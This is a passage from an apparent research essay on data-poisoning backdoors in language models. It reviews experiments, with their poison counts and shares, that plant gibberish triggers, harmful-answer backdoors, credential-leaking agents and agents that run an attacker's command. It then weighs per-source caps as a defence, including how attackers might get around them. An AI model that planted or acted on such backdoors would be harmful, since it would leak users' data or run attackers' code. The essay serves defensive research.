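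Later training can also undo some of the damage. Souly and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models on 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples, about as many as had planted the backdoor, reduced it sharply. With at least 100, its success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. But as in the similar test on Pythia, the experimenters knew which behaviour to correct.

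### A backdoor that needed about a thousand examples

An attack can need many more than a few dozen poisoned examples, although results like these have encouraged the view that a few dozen are generally enough. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models, describes small poison counts, often less than 1% of the data, as a regular finding in earlier work. A more recent experiment with a more complicated behaviour needed far more.

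*SilentCall* studies agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software tools. The researchers trained an agent to do its normal work and also to send out a user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year, without mentioning this in its reply. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

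No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, however little clean data there was, and runs commonly installed it only with about 1,000 or more. Even then, the result depended heavily on the random seed. In one setting with 2,000 poisoned examples, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with backdoor success rates from 23% to 99.7%, despite nearly identical training losses.

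The results are less orderly when the runs are sorted by poison share. The backdoor installed in 22 of 48 runs with a share between 25% and 35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a share between 35% and 45%. *SilentCall* concludes that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor installs, and that success shows no steady trend with poison share.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. At the extremes, success does line up with the poisoned share. The attack succeeded in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15% and in all four above 65%. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments. Even with the most clean data, 750 poisoned examples were 19% of the total, so no run combined a large count with a small share. The experiment shows that a high share can't make up for too few poisoned examples, but not that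 1,000 of them would still work among 100,000 clean ones.

The clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and the rest appeared often enough for a tester to notice. This fits Clarke and colleagues' explanation that the model learns from clean examples when not to show the behaviour. An attacker who contributes a small part of someone else's dataset doesn't need to supply those clean examples, because the rest of the dataset already contains them.

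The next table sets these fine-tuning results side by side.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned examples and success rate | Passes through the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a name as positive | Tk-Instruct 3B | 100 for 93% | 10 | Wan and colleagues |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 30 for 76–80% (fitted curve) | 1 | Souly and colleagues |
| Answering in German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 for over 80% | 1 | Souly and colleagues |
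| Hidden tool use | Qwen3-4B | From 750, commonly about 1,000, for at least 90% | 2 | *SilentCall* |

The number of poisoned examples needed differs about thirtyfold between the harmful-request backdoor and the hidden tool use, even though the poisoned share of the data seems to matter little in either. Some of the difference must come from the models, learning rates and standards of success. The behaviours also differ in difficulty. Llama could already answer questions and only had to stop refusing after three very unusual words. The agent had to add a long, exact command to its normal work, and the only cue was a different year in an otherwise ordinary date.

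A cap based on the pretraining experiment's 250 documents would therefore be far too loose for some fine-tuning attacks and stricter than necessary for others. A developer can't know in advance which behaviour an attacker will choose, so they should plan for the lowest credible threshold, which in fine-tuning is a few dozen examples or fewer.

### Who supplies the examples

A source in pretraining is usually a website, but in fine-tuning it may be a contractor who writes answers, an annotator who labels or ranks them, a user account whose conversations the developer collects, or a donated dataset. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI used prompts that customers typed into its online interface, that the developers of Super-NaturalInstructions (the collection behind Tk-Instruct) encouraged anyone to submit tasks, and that Google combined more than a thousand open datasets to train FLAN-PaLM.

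Contractors are probably the easiest sources to trace, because someone has to pay them and the developer can record who wrote each example. With a web domain, the developer may not know who owns it or notice when it changes hands. Posing as a second contractor also takes more effort than buying a second domain, because the attacker has to get hired again under another name. But if a staffing company supplies the workers, the developer may know only the company. All the company's workers would then share a cap on the company, and a cap on each worker would depend on the company's records.

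User accounts are closer to websites, because one person can open many where registration is free, even though a developer can see which account sent a message. The low chance that any given message is used for training often protects the developer. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model on only a small fraction of the prompts users had submitted, so any particular attacker's text would probably have been left out.

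A donated dataset has a named uploader, who may have gathered the examples from hundreds of other people. If the developer treats the whole dataset as one source, a strict cap excludes most of it, and a loose cap admits enough poisoned examples for an attack.

Limiting each dataset separately can also miss poison spread across many datasets. Wan and colleagues tried to ruin a model's output on every task, using 756 poisoned examples in total and changing only how many tasks they spread them over. With all the examples in two tasks, the trigger reduced performance by 10.6 points on average, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop in an unpoisoned model. With the examples spread over 36 tasks, about 21 in each, the drop was 43 to 46 points. If each task comes as its own dataset, a cap of 21 examples per dataset would block the two-task attack but allow the much more damaging 36-task attack. The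 cap would help only if the attacker found it difficult to get into 36 datasets.

A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model during fine-tuning, so a useful cap on individual contributors would have to be lower than what one contractor can easily write in a week or two. With a limit of 20 examples each, a dataset of 10,000 would need at least 500 contributors, and the developer would have to hire, train and check all of them.

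Records of who contributed each example are useful even without a cap. A developer who finds one poisoned example can remove everything else from the same contributor and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. This works for contractors if the developer recorded who wrote each example, but a donated dataset may arrive without that information.

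## Attacks that survive post-training, and attacks where the share matters

Souly and colleagues arrived at the figure of 250 documents by testing models without post-training, but people mostly use post-trained models. Two other groups put poisoned models through full post-training. Their results suggest that some planted behaviours survive easily, while others need far more than 250 documents or disappear altogether.

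### Four attacks at a 0.1% share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless conversations and finished with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested four attacks, each on a separate set of models.

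| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of its prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or one false claim, over another | No | Persisted |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as having persisted if the model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a weak standard. The gibberish attack met it easily. The second attack matters because companies often put confidential instructions in a chatbot's prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did from clean models, but in the smallest model it extracted slightly less.

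The third attack's failure is harder to interpret, because the poison did change the models. When the trigger followed a harmful request, they often produced incoherent text, which is not useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, in which case a more capable model could still be vulnerable. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training did not remove the backdoors they had planted, but they had planted them after pretraining, by fine-tuning directly on large amounts of malicious data.

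When the poison enters training also matters. About 30 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to make Llama answer harmful requests when no safety training followed. Here, 100 million poisoned tokens in pretraining did not have this effect.

For the fourth attack, Zhang and colleagues wrote questions about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with answers that always favoured one side, a kind of planted preference that Graf and colleagues later used too. Zhang's team put only 40 questions per pair into the training data, or 4,000 in all. These exchanges are so short that each would have had to appear hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. Even in several formats, many would be exact copies, and a developer who removes duplicates would delete most of them.

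Zhang and colleagues tested lower shares only for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. Each gibberish reply was 256 bytes long, and a token covers at least one byte, so a million tokens probably came to 3,000 documents or more. The threshold would then lie between a few hundred and a few thousand short documents. That is compatible with the later finding that 250 longer documents were enough, but Zhang and colleagues used only one corpus size, so their result can't confirm that the required number is fixed.

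### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the open Qwen3 architecture, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

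In the main runs, poison again made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Post-training used clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a specific company's name. Such a path could already exist on the victim's computer, so the attacker might not need to do anything after the poisoning. The backdoor also worked on paths that weren't in the poison, at almost exactly the same rate as on those that were.

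Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitated conversations with poison that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The prose worked much better, succeeding on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and the 4B model, against 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Prose is also harder for filters to recognise as an attack.

A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by pointing out that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The table also gives the single-attempt success rate for the prose poison, averaged over three training runs.

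| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure therefore corresponds to about an even chance of success on any one attempt. For the rare trigger, successes also clustered on a few prompts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

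Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, although individual runs varied widely. The three 1.7B runs with the ordinary trigger ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. All three model sizes had the same amount of poison and clean text, so the averages suggest that larger models learn this backdoor more readily.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning, made the backdoor much stronger. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's average success rate on the 4B models rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, then changed little in later stages. Before fine-tuning, the models had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what the poison taught it about the trigger. The attack on safety training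 may have failed because that training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On command-line tests without a trigger, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command.

### Half a million tokens in two experiments

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, down to 0.0005% of the training text. In 100 billion tokens, that is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. They report that the attack still had some effect at this level, which at first seems to further support a small, fixed threshold.

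The effect was tiny, however. Given 32 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, the 4B agent issued the command at least once on 14 prompts (1.4%), and in 0.07% of individual attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably caused those few successes. But this backdoor was far less reliable than the one that 250 gibberish documents produced.

The 500,000 tokens were also split into 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, compared with 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens. Under a cap that counts documents, the first set would be ten times as large, although the two contain nearly the same amount of text.

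The next table gives the success rates for the rare trigger, counting a success when at least one of 32 attempts works. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B model, 40 billion tokens | 4B model, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 20.0% |

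These runs can't confirm that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. In the 4B column, the corpus stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus fell together. Across the columns, the corpus and the model both grew, and a larger model may learn the backdoor more easily.

The results are also too erratic for any simple rule. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate went from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8% as the model and corpus grew. The 20.8% is even more surprising because three 1.7B models in the main experiment trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the share, and none exceeded 9.4%. The main runs had more clean text, which might have weakened the backdoor, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues attribute the 4B model's slightly worse result with 50,000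 documents than with 2,500 to chance.

The experiment shows that 250 documents are not enough for some backdoors. With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents failed at all three model sizes, and 2,500 failed at the two sizes where Hu and colleagues tried that many. The 250 documents held only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text in the gibberish experiment, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result.

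Post-training is probably not the only reason the rare-trigger command backdoor needed more poisoned data. It barely worked with 10 million poisoned tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly survived post-training with a million. Differences in the models and training data may explain some of this gap, but a long, exact command also seems harder to plant than noise.

The most successful attack has the largest gap between the document counts tested. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary trigger on the 4B model with 250 poisoned documents, which never worked, and with about 500,000, which worked on 92.7% of prompts. The number needed could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. It could also be lower for the much larger models that companies deploy, if vulnerability keeps rising with size.

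Developers could narrow the range by deliberately adding harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs, at several different shares of the training data, and checking which ones survive to the end, as Zhang and colleagues propose. This would test realistic model sizes without a separate pretraining run for each share.

### Damage to ordinary text

An attacker might want to make a model worse at everything instead of planting a backdoor. Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage follows a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and ε is the poison share. Their models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens. Some of the poison contained gibberish, and some switched from English to French. Both kinds included a trigger, but the researchers measured the damage on clean text without the trigger.

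The exponent *a* determines how much dilution helps. If the share falls by a factor of ten, the damage falls by a factor of 3.2 when *a* is 0.5, by 10 when it is 1 and by 100 when it is 2. For any positive *a*, an attacker must keep the share constant to keep the damage constant, so a corpus ten times as large requires ten times as much poison.

This is only approximate for a growing corpus, because longer training also changes *C* and *a*. Halder and colleagues used larger poison shares than backdoor researchers do, and they warn that the law may not extend to very small shares. It would be risky to use the law to predict the damage from a few hundred documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

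### Why one attack depends on count and the other on share

A model with a single adjustable number, θ, shows how clean text limits general damage. Suppose clean text is best predicted at θ₀, and the clean loss (the average prediction error) rises by *h*(θ − θ₀)²/2 as θ moves away. The constant *h* measures how strongly clean text pulls θ back. Poison pushes θ with a constant force *g*. For a small poison share ε, the two forces balance where

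$$h(\theta-\theta_0) + \varepsilon g \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta-\theta_0 \approx -\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}.$$

Putting this shift back into the clean loss gives

$$\text{increase in clean loss} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2 g^2}{2h}.$$

Halving the poison share halves the shift in the weights and cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this result: for smooth models trained to their best solution, damage normally grows with the square of the poison share (an exponent of 2). The proof requires that moving the weights in any direction away from the clean-data solution increases the loss on clean data.

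A backdoor with an invented trigger doesn't meet that condition. If a second number, φ, affects only what the model does after the trigger, clean text doesn't pull on it. So *h* is zero, and *n* poisoned documents move φ by about *n* steps however large the corpus is. In this simplified picture, φ depends on the number of poisoned documents, whereas θ depends on their share of the corpus.

Real networks don't separate the two so neatly. Halder and colleagues argue that in many directions, clean text pulls on the weights only weakly. Poison can push the weights a long way in those directions before training ends, which may explain why their measured exponents were not whole numbers.

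The effect of scarce clean data can be seen in a regression model in which each example affects only one of many parameters. The model clips extreme values at the level that minimises the damage. Clean examples dilute the poison when every parameter receives plenty of them, but when each receives only a few, one poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects. For one distribution of the data, the damage grows in proportion to the poison share when clean examples are plentiful, and to the square root of that share when they are scarce. Dilution therefore helps much less when clean examples are scarce, even against general damage.

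The same reasoning suggests that planted preferences fall between the two extremes. Clean text discusses well-known car makers and printers, so it can counteract false praise for one of them, but only the text on that subject helps. A preference about an obscure company should therefore take less poison than one about a famous company. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack only at a 0.1% share, so their results don't show how the amount of competing text affects how much poison is needed.

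### Implications for a cap

The next table shows how many domains an attacker would need to get all the poison admitted from one monthly crawl if the cap admits ten documents per domain, as in the earlier example. The last row assumes that the poison must make up 0.1% of the Olmo 3 mix and that its documents are as long as those in the gibberish experiment.

| Attack | Poisoned documents | Domains needed | Domains needed if the corpus doubles |
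|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare word | 250 | 25 | About 25, if the count stays fixed |
| Attacker's command, at the amount that worked on the 4B model | About 500,000 | 50,000 | Unknown |
| General damage at a 0.1% share | About 3.5 million | 350,000 | 700,000 |

The cap most restricts attacks that cause general damage, which developers are also most likely to notice in routine tests. It least restricts simple backdoors with rare triggers, which ordinary tests are least likely to detect. The command backdoor may be the strongest argument for a cap, because it is dangerous and hidden, and the only amounts of poisoned data known to work well are large. That argument would weaken considerably if someone showed that 5,000 documents were enough, since an attacker would then need 500 domains instead of 50,000.

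A cap also removes clean text, which has a cost of its own. The scaling law behind the Chinchilla ratio, which Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) discuss in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, estimates the loss of a model with *P* parameters trained on *D* tokens as

$$L = \frac{406.4}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69.$$

Suppose a cap cuts a corpus from 200 billion tokens to 100 billion and the developer can't replace the lost half. The middle term rises from about 0.28 to 0.34, which increases perplexity by about 6%. Against an attacker who only wants to lower general quality, the cap would help only if the poisoning it prevented would have raised perplexity by more than that.

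The cap would do less harm for a developer with spare text, such as the Olmo team, whose final mix used about a third of the web documents that remained after filtering and deduplication. The harm also depends on which pages the cap removes, which the formula ignores because it treats all tokens as equally useful. *Scaling Laws Revisited* argues that they are not, and adds a measure of data quality to the law. A cap might do very little harm if it mostly removed repetitive pages from large shopping sites, but could do more than the formula's estimate if it removed most of Wikipedia.

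## How a per-source cap limits a poisoning campaign

A per-source cap turns the number of poisoned documents an attack needs into a number of sources the attacker must control. Suppose a developer admits at most *c* documents from each source in each window of time, such as a month. An attacker who controls *s* sources for *w* windows can then add at most *c* × *s* × *w* poisoned documents. For an attack with a threshold count of *T*, the attacker needs

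$$s \ge \frac{T}{c \times w}.$$

This arithmetic holds for any model and any kind of poison, provided the developer credits every document to the right source. Uncertainty about how models learn affects only *T*.

With a cap of 20 documents a month, one source can add 240 in a year and 260 by the end of month 13, which is more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. A lifetime cap of 20 documents per source stops this slow attack, because the attacker then needs 13 sources, however long they wait.

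The next table repeats the calculation for 75 poisoned examples, which is in the range that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, and for 1,000, which is about what the hidden tool use required. Both were fine-tuning attacks, so the source would be a contractor or an account.

| Threshold count | Month in which one source reaches it, at 20 a month | Sources needed within one year, at 20 a month | Sources needed with a lifetime cap of 20 |
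|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 250 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 50 |

At 20 poisoned documents a month, one source reaches 100 after five months. The pretraining threshold could be anywhere above 100, so the developer shouldn't treat the twelve months before the source reaches 250 as safe.

Per-window caps are also much weaker for a developer who trains on old crawls. The raw data for Olmo 3 came from 104 Common Crawl archives. A cap of 20 documents per archive would let one source contribute 2,080, and a cap of one would still allow 104. Someone who starts an attack today can't add pages to past crawls, but a site that has hosted poisoned documents for years could use its allowance in each of them. So for a corpus built from archives, the lifetime cap provides most of the protection. Enforcing it requires a running total for every source, which is little work compared with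 crawling.

### Why the cap should be a fixed number

A developer could instead cap each source at a fixed percentage of the corpus, which seems fairer to large sites. The allowance would then grow with the corpus, while the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changes. If the cap is one document per million, a source may add 20 documents to a corpus of 20 million, and an attacker who needs 250 must control 13 sources. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, with 3.15 billion documents, the same cap allows 3,150 documents per source, enough for a dozen such attacks.

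A cap set at a small percentage can still admit many documents from one source. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the most common domain in C4, a widely used web corpus, supplied less than 0.05% of the documents. A cap of 0.05% would therefore remove nothing from C4, and in the Olmo mix it would allow almost 1.6 million documents from one source.

A fixed cap on the number of documents per source is also the better choice against attacks that need a fixed share of the data, because the number of sources they need then rises with the size of the corpus. A percentage cap works better against these attacks than against those that need a fixed number of documents, because the number of sources needed stays the same at every corpus size.

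### Spreading the poison over time

A monthly cap delays an attacker, but spreading the poisoned documents over a year doesn't weaken the attack if the developer collects the whole year's data, shuffles it and trains the model once. Shuffling mixes January's documents with December's, so 240 poisoned documents that arrived over twelve months have the same effect as 240 that arrived in one.

The figure of 250 documents is already for poison scattered through a whole pretraining run, so a cap that forces an attacker to add documents slowly only delays the attack.

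The cap helps somewhat by slowing the attack. The attacker has to keep a site online and off blocklists for longer, and the developer may start training before the attack is complete. Under the cap of 20 documents a month, the training data would contain at most 120 documents from one source after six months. But if the developer trains the next model on the whole archive, its training data will include those 120 documents and any the source has added since.

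Continual training could be different. Suppose the developer updates an existing model every month using only that month's text. The clean text in later updates may weaken what the model learned from earlier poison. As a crude model, assume that poison loses a constant fraction of its effect each month and keeps a fraction *r*. One source that adds *c* documents every month then has an effect equivalent to

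$$c\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

fresh documents in the long run. If *c* is 20 and *r* is 0.5, the total levels off at 40. It stays below 250 forever as long as *r* is below 0.92, which means that the model forgets at least 8% a month. In that case a monthly cap would do the work of a lifetime cap.

Nobody has measured *r* for monthly updates. In the fine-tuning experiments, enough clean training almost completely removed Llama's early backdoor, but the pretraining evidence is less encouraging. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of training time. This forgetting slows over time, so old poison would retain more of its effect than a constant *r* implies. A developer who mixes older text into each update would also train on the old poison again.

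### Choosing which documents to keep

When a source offers more documents than the cap allows, the developer has to choose among them, and the choice matters most for large sites where outsiders can post. Suppose *m* of a source's *M* documents are poisoned. If the developer picks *c* of them at random, the average number of poisoned documents admitted is

$$c \times \frac{m}{M}.$$

If a site has a million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and the cap admits 10,000 at random, the expected number of poisoned documents admitted is 10. The actual number will typically vary by about three, and the probability of admitting 250 is negligible. For the expected number to reach 250, the attacker would need 25,000 poisoned documents on the site.

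Under a per-source cap, clean documents compete with poisoned ones for a limited number of places, so dilution works, although it failed in the pretraining experiments. The more clean documents a site has, the harder it is for an outsider to get many poisoned ones admitted.

This protection disappears if the developer takes documents in order of arrival. An attacker with automated accounts can post as soon as the window opens and get all 1,000 documents in before the quota fills. Keeping the documents with the highest quality scores has a similar weakness, because an attacker can score drafts with public filters and post only the ones that do well.

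One convenient way to select pages at random is to hash each page's address, which means scrambling it into a number by a fixed rule, and keep the pages with the lowest numbers. An attacker who knows the rule can work out in advance which addresses it will select. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the calculation.

| How the developer selects 10,000 of a million documents | Outsider with 1,000 poisoned documents | Owner of the site |
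|---|---|---|
| At random | About 10 admitted | Up to 10,000 |
| In order of arrival | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| By quality score | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |

No rule for choosing which pages fill a site's quota helps against the site's owner, or anyone who buys or breaks into the site, because they can replace every page. A quota of 10,000 is forty times what the gibberish attack needed, so a cap that large protects only against outsiders. To stop an owner, the cap has to be lower than the number of poisoned documents the attack needs, but a cap that low removes nearly everything from a large legitimate site.

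### What to treat as one source

Blogging platforms are among the largest sources on the web. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr among the most common domains in the corpus behind the Falcon language models. A cap by domain is too strict for these platforms, but a cap by host is too loose. With a cap of 20 documents per host, an attacker could open 13 free blogs and get 260 documents admitted.

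A per-blog cap and a per-platform cap work much better together than either does alone. Suppose a platform has a million blogs and each offers 20 documents. The developer accepts at most 20 documents from each blog and 10,000 from the whole platform, chosen at random. An attacker with 13 blogs supplies 260 of the 20 million candidates and would get an average of 0.13 documents admitted. To average 250, the attacker would need 25,000 blogs. The combination works only because the platform has so many honest authors, and it gives no protection if the attacker owns the platform.

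If a per-host cap treats each subdomain as a separate host, a university with a hundred departmental subdomains would have a hundred allowances, and anyone who controlled the university's domain could create more. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, counts hosts this way and notes that an analysis by institution would require merging related subdomains.

Ideally, the cap would apply to each person or organisation that controls a set of sites, so an attacker with 13 domains would count as one source. Web pages rarely show reliably who controls them, but some contain clues, such as the publisher identifiers that Graf and colleagues could read from advertising code in crawled pages. Two sites with the same identifier probably belong to the same business, but an attacker can avoid this link by running no advertising.

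### Documents, tokens and repeated passes

A cap on the number of documents per source doesn't limit their length. *RefinedGAW* reports that one host supplied 9.3% of the tokens in the web-page part of the German corpus but only 0.09% of the documents, so its documents were about a hundred times as long as the average. An attacker could put several triggers, each followed by gibberish, into one long page. Developers usually cut long documents into pieces for training, so one such page might act as several poisoned documents.

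A cap on tokens alone has the opposite weakness, because it can admit many short documents. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a developer might replace a cap of 20 documents with one of 33,600 tokens. That would admit 168 documents of about 200 tokens each, the length Hu and colleagues used for their command backdoor. The sensible choice is to apply both limits and stop admitting text from a source when it reaches either one.

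The developer also has to decide whether to count pages before or after filtering. Counting raw pages makes the cap stricter only if the filters remove many of the attacker's pages. Graf and colleagues estimate that only 5.5% of pages whose extracted text includes an injected comment survive the filters. At that rate, a cap of 20 raw pages per source would let about one page from each source into the corpus. An attacker who needed 250 pages in a single window would then need about 228 sources, compared with 13 if the cap counted pages after filtering. But an attacker who writes whole pages and tests them against public filters could get nearly all of them through.

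A cap on raw pages would hurt honest sites more than attackers, because honest sites don't write with the filters in mind. Only about one raw document in eighty reached the Olmo mix, so a quota of 20 raw pages would often leave a site with nothing. Counting after filtering and deduplication gives honest sites their full allowance of usable pages, and the limit of *c* documents holds even if the filters miss all the poison.

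Repetition can then raise the number again. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes planting 50 harmless test conversations in the pretraining data to study poisoning. Each was included twice, so the model trained on 100 poisoned examples. The Olmo developers repeated their highest-scoring web text up to seven times. At seven repetitions, 20 admitted documents would produce 140 exposures, and 36 would produce more than 250.

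Repetition clearly matters, since the James Bond attack became much weaker with fewer passes, though training on one document seven times may not teach a model as much as training on seven different documents. A cautious developer would count every repeat towards the cap, or repeat text only from sources they have reason to trust.

### A limit that does not need to recognise poison

A per-source cap of 20 admits at most 20 documents from each source, whatever they contain, so an attacker cannot get more in by rewriting them. An attacker can get past a filter by rewriting a document until it passes, because a filter catches only text that someone has thought to look for.

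Some poisoning attacks evade filters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference using ordinary-looking fine-tuning examples. None of the eleven dataset-level defences they tried reliably stopped the attack, even when another model had reworded every answer. They conclude that developers should combine records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and on the trained model.

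Their attack supports limiting each contributor, but not to a fixed number of examples. Its success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned. A cap of 20 examples would hold one contributor to 0.2% of a 10,000-example dataset, far below those shares. The cap would not help if the developer bought the whole dataset from the attacker and exempted it.

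A cap also does not remove the poisoned documents it admits. It helps only if they are too few for the attack to work, which depends on how many the attack needs and how much the attacker must pay for extra sources.

### The cost in clean text

Most websites are small, and a few are very large. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer, in a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. A cap of 1,000 documents would therefore affect only about one domain in 800, but those domains hold a large part of the text.

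The two counts allow a rough estimate of how much text a cap would remove. Wettig and colleagues describe domain sizes as following Zipf's law, meaning that a domain's size is inversely proportional to its rank. If the domain ranked 18,500th has about 1,000 documents, then the domain ranked *r*th has about 18.5 million divided by *r*. This gives a reasonable one or two documents for the smallest domains, but about 6% of all documents for the largest, far more than the largest domain's 0.05% share of C4. The last column of the table therefore repeats the estimate with each domain limited to 0.05%.

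| Lifetime cap per domain | Documents kept under Zipf's law | Documents kept if no domain starts with more than 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 62% |
| 100 | 31% | 43% |
| 20 | 22% | 30% |

On these assumptions, a cap strict enough to force the gibberish attacker to use 13 domains would discard at least two-thirds of the documents. A full corpus would lose more, because each domain has more pages in the whole archive than in the 200-billion-token sample. A cap of 1,000 would discard far fewer documents, but it would let a single domain supply four times the 250 documents the attacker needs.

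The text that a cap removes may also be better than average. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored about three million pages with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. Between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores was between hosts, so some hosts are consistently better than others. He then simulated ways to spend a fixed crawling budget. One fetched the same small number of pages from every host. Another sampled three pages from each host, then crawled the best-scoring hosts in full, and collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per page fetched. This advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew.

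The equal-depth crawl is close to a flat cap, so the comparison gives some idea of how much useful text a flat cap would exclude. It is an imperfect guide because Ostendorff counted classifier scores and did not train models on the results. The efficient policy would also be easy to exploit. A hostile owner could publish well-written pages throughout the site, score highly on the sample of three, and have the entire site crawled. The classifiers estimate whether text is useful for training, and useful text can still contain hidden poison.

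Some corpora draw heavily on a small number of sources, so a cap of 20 documents per source would remove much of what they were built to include. *What's In My Big Data?* found that one website of scientific papers supplied more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. In the German academic corpus, 37 hosts supplied half of the tokens from web pages.

### Exempting trusted sources

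The cap could exempt large sources that the developer has checked. Developers already treat some of them separately. Wettig and colleagues note that developers commonly add selected sites, such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, to crawled text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes removing every Wikipedia page from the crawl because the developers planned to use Wikipedia's own published copy instead. An exemption could work the same way, with a separate process for each large source and a strict cap on everything else.

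At one hour per domain, a team of twenty could review all 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents in about six months. A developer could start with the few hundred largest and leave the rest under the cap. News publishers and scholarly repositories would be good candidates for review, since Ostendorff found that they account for much of the high-quality text that Common Crawl knows about but doesn't fetch.

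The formula doesn't limit what an attacker can add through an exempt source. A review can establish that a site's owner is reputable, but not that everyone who can write there is, and it goes out of date if the site changes owners. For sites with many contributors, a high cap with random selection is safer than a full exemption. In the earlier example, such a cap admitted 10 of an outsider's 1,000 documents.

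### Current practice

No published paper appears to test a per-source cap on a language model or describe a developer using one to prevent poisoning. Companies that keep their data pipelines private could be using such caps.

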